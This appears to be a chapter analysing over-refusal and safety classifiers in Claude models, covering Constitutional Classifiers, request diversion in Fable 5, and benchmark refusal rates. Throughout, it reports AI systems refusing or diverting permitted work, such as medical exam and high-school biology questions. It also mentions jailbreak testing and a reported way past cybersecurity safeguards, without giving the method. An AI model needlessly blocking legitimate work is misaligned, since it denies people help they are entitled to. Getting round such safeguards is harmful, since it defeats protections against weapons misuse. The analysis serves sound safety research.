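Models make larger errors on *BioTIER* (2026), a harder test that mixes biology prompts a model should refuse with ones it should answer. Of ten Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 wrongly accepted the fewest dangerous prompts (14 and 20). Among closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private), the same two wrongly refused the most harmless prompts (33 and 28). Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, wrongly accepted about 300 dangerous prompts.

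The remaining dangerous answers were concentrated in a few subjects. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly accepted 6 of the 12 prompts in one theme, and Opus 4.8 accepted 10. These made up more than 40% of all the dangerous prompts each model accepted. A stricter threshold for all of biology would therefore add refusals mostly where the models were already strict enough.

### Teaching a model to refuse less

One remedy, used in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, is to train on harmless requests built to contain the misleading cues. Developers usually add general harmless conversations to the training data, but few of these resemble harmful requests. In the earlier example, adding 600 harmless requests with the word "kill" would lower the harmful share of such requests from 99% to 25%. The word alone would then predict refusal poorly, so the model would have to learn to use the rest of the sentence.

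The paper reports that, across several training methods and model families, this substantially reduced over-refusal while the models kept a strong defense against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The labeling is the weak point because another language model, GPT-4o, extracts the triggers, and the paper acknowledges that it can miss subtle harmful intent. If a harmful request ends up among the harmless examples, the model learns to answer similar requests.

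*Discern Truth from Falsehood* pursues the same goal by contrasting truly toxic prompts with ones that only seem toxic. It warns that training a model more strongly to reject truly toxic prompts can also make it reject more of those that only seem toxic.

Other researchers change the refusals in the training data instead of the requests. A typical refusal contains a statement that the model won't help and a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* compares models trained on the statement, the reason or both. Because a stock statement fits every harmful request, a model could learn to produce it in response to one alarming word. Training on reasons should make this shortcut harder to learn, since each reason has to fit the particular request.

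Evidence from newer Claude models is mixed on whether reducing needless refusals leads to more harmful answers. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model while still responding safely to most harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects but gave undesirable answers to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A developer can therefore reduce over-refusal without a large loss of safety, but has to measure both kinds of error to know whether it has done so.

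### Separate classifiers for requests and replies

A developer can also leave the model's own refusals alone and add a separate safeguard. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic describe two language models used as classifiers, one that checks what the user writes and one that checks the reply as the model produces it. They are meant to stop people from extracting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

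The researchers start from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language that describes both sides of the boundary. For chemical weapons, the harmful side includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The harmless side includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. They then create the training data in these steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover all the categories, along with harmful and harmless replies.
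2. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Programs translate, paraphrase and otherwise vary the examples, so that the classifiers meet the same content in many forms.
4. A language model generates attempts to get around the safeguards, which the researchers add as further examples.
5. The researchers add a large pool of harmless conversations from contractors.

Sharma and colleagues describe the list of permitted categories as essential for limiting over-refusals. Without it, the training data would contain few cases just outside the forbidden area, so the classifiers could not reliably learn where that area ends. The constraints inferred from an expert driver had the same problem wherever the expert had never driven.

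The reply classifier has to act before the reply is complete. It is trained with the loss

$$\lambda\, L_{\text{text}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} L\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

where *t*<sub>1:T′</sub> is the first *T′* tokens (words or parts of words) of a reply with *T* tokens, and *y* is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. The first term keeps the classifier good at predicting ordinary text, with a weight of λ. The second compares the label with the classifier's prediction after every token.

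Every opening of a harmful reply gets the label "harmful", even if the opening itself is innocent, so the fear radius is in effect as long as the whole episode. This doesn't necessarily make the boundary too wide, because harmless replies may open the same way. If one in five replies with a given opening turns out harmful, the best prediction is a 20% chance of harm. The shield stops the reply only when the predicted chance passes a threshold.

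The early versions of these classifiers put robustness first and refused far too much. An improved version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, gave these results:

| | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts refused, automated test | 14% | More than 95% |
| Refusals on ordinary claude.ai traffic | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
| Computing cost of replies | Baseline | 23.7% higher |

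The share of jailbreak attempts that were not refused fell from 86% to less than 5%, while about one additional conversation in 260 was refused. This is a good tradeoff, partly because the topic is narrow. Few ordinary users ask about anything close to purifying restricted chemicals, so the prohibition can extend past the harmful requests without affecting many of them. The bound on how much intrinsic fear can reduce an agent's reward similarly depends on how much time the best policy spends in the penalized region.

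### Screening everything cheaply

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both costs. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each reply together with the request. This closed a gap in the older design, because some replies look harmless without the request they answer. People paid to attack the systems found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, about half the rate. But the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

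To reduce compute, the researchers put a lighter classifier in front of it. The first classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of the traffic, to the second. Only the second can refuse, so the first classifier's boundary can be much too wide without users noticing, as long as the second's is accurate. In the tested system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, so the pair used about 43% as much as running the second on everything. With newer models and other technical improvements, the total fell to less than a fifth of the single classifier's, while the rate of serious weaknesses stayed about the same.

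The first stage of the final version is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers that the language model already produces while writing its reply, so it needs almost no extra computing. One token can give a misleadingly high score, so the researchers train the probe on scores averaged over several consecutive tokens. With a window of four, scores of 0, 0, 8 and 0 average 2, while four scores of 8 average 8. They also give more weight in training to the tokens that matter most for the harm. The original loss discourages the probe from rating an innocent opening as harmless if the reply becomes harmful later, but the new weighting allows this.

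The complete system used less than a fortieth as much computation as the single classifier. In a test on real traffic where it could not block anything, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the rate of needless refusals is at most 0.05%. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no one found a method that got the system to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

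This version was therefore better on both errors than the older one, which moving a threshold could not have achieved. It improved because the classifiers received more of the relevant state, the request as well as the reply, and because the second stage combined two kinds of evidence.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has classifiers that cover much wider areas. They screen for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. In Anthropic's own apps, the system sends a flagged request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of refusing it, and tells the user. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

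Diversion makes a wide boundary easier to justify, because a needless diversion costs the user less than a needless refusal. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the harm from answering it and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If answering a harmful request is 999 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the system should refuse any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If the system instead diverts requests to a weaker model that can't cause the harm, and diversion is only a tenth as bad for the user as refusal, the threshold falls to about 0.01%. A system that diverts requests should therefore act on a wider range of them than one that refuses.

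Anthropic made the boundary very wide. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. The company said a narrower boundary would have taken longer to develop and delayed the release.

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, measured the effect on medical questions. They compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which refused at most 0.4% of the questions in these tests:

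| Test | Refused by Fable 5 | Fable 5's accuracy, refusals counted as wrong | Fable 5's accuracy on answered questions | Accuracy of the other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing questions) | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 94.3% to 96.0% |
| PubMedQA (questions on research papers) | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 71.7% to 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exam questions) | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 50.5% to 54.6% |

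Fable 5's classifiers seem unlikely to have blocked mainly hard questions on MedQA, a pattern that could inflate its accuracy in the comparison on answered questions. Of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, 215 were answered correctly by all three other models.

The refused questions were often about basic science. On MedQA, 92% of them came from the first stage of the licensing exam, which covers preclinical science, compared with 45% of the answered questions. Many first-stage questions are about how a disease or drug works, so they share more vocabulary with biological research than questions about treating a patient do. This fits the idea that refusals depended more on a question's topic than on its potential for harm.

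On RareBench, where a model has to suggest diagnoses from a list of symptoms, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. When the researchers reworded the prompt, it still refused 1,011 of those 1,115. They report refusal rates ranging from 99.7% in a collection dominated by inherited metabolic diseases to 48.8% in one where the answered cases were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. They attribute these rates to the original prompt, but these figures imply exactly 1,011 refusals in total, so the rates evidently come from the reworded one. Fable 5 was also inconsistent within a single diagnosis, answering two of the three Marfan syndrome cases in one collection and refusing the third.

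Okonkwo and colleagues were surprised that none of the 1,945 refused items in their study went to Opus 4.8. The reason, according to the system card, is that Anthropic's apps send flagged requests to that model automatically, but the API blocks them by default, and programmers have to set up the switch themselves. When the classifier flags a request, a patient using the app could therefore get a somewhat weaker answer, while a researcher using the API could get none.

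These results do not necessarily contradict the 0.01% over-refusal rate that Anthropic reported for Fable 5 in the API, because the two tests measured different things. Anthropic's test covered 16 policy areas, not medical exams, and ran with model switching active, so a harmless request that Opus 4.8 answered presumably did not count as a refusal.

In other tests, the effect also depended heavily on the subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw diversions on about 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

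The anonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested 15 academic questions in each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked all 15 in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of 15 in virology. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. The study is too small to show that the classifier blocks high-school biology more often than virology. If it blocked both equally often, all four answered questions would fall in virology by chance about 5% of the time. But the results do show that the blocking extends across biology as a whole, since the giraffe question carries no plausible danger.

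When software agents work on long tasks, a diversion can affect more than one reply. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran coding agents in 801 trials with diversion from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 switched on. Opus 4.8 produced at least one reply in 27.6% of the trials, compared with the 20.9% that Anthropic reports for the same benchmark. It produced every reply in 12.9% of the trials, and both models replied in the other affected trials. The agent receives no sign of the switch, so a developer who doesn't check which model replied could attribute Opus 4.8's mistakes to Fable 5. The paper does not separate wrong diversions from justified ones.

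### Adjusting the boundary after release

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Saunders and colleagues likewise began with a strict threshold for their game blockers and loosened it until the agent could learn.

A later post by Anthropic lists four categories of cybersecurity requests and how it intends the classifiers to treat them:

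| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it | Block until the company can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other available tools can also find | Allow many, but block a large share as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, security training | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

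In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but says that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, the method had only given access to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The additional false alarms therefore came mainly from protecting a margin around the most dangerous requests, rather than from blocking those requests themselves.

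Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced the number of biology-related requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. After the update, most questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork reached Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which was by then Claude Opus 5.

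The 85% figure counts all biology diversions, including correct ones. As for missed diversions, Anthropic says only that it verified the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Without miss rates for both versions, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

Developers can correct an overly wide boundary here more easily than a robot can, because they can read the requests that a classifier blocked and judge whether they were harmless. Anthropic keeps traffic for Fable 5 for 30 days, partly for this purpose. By September 2026, an Anthropic help page listed biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. However, users who stop asking about a subject after repeated refusals leave no further requests for developers to review.

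Anthropic deliberately keeps a wide safety margin in cybersecurity. It chose a larger margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks, although its classifiers unintentionally blocked fewer requests than Fable 5's had at launch. The Fable 5.1 classifiers also let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page says the newer model still sends many cybersecurity and biology requests to less capable models.

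Better classifiers cannot resolve every case, because a security tester with permission to break into a network and a criminal without it may use identical words. A boundary that depends only on the conversation must be wrong about one of them. The rule for the walker in the lava corridor had the same problem when it included the walker's position but not its speed. Anthropic now offers verification programs that relax the safeguards for approved security professionals and life scientists, which in effect adds the user's identity to the state.
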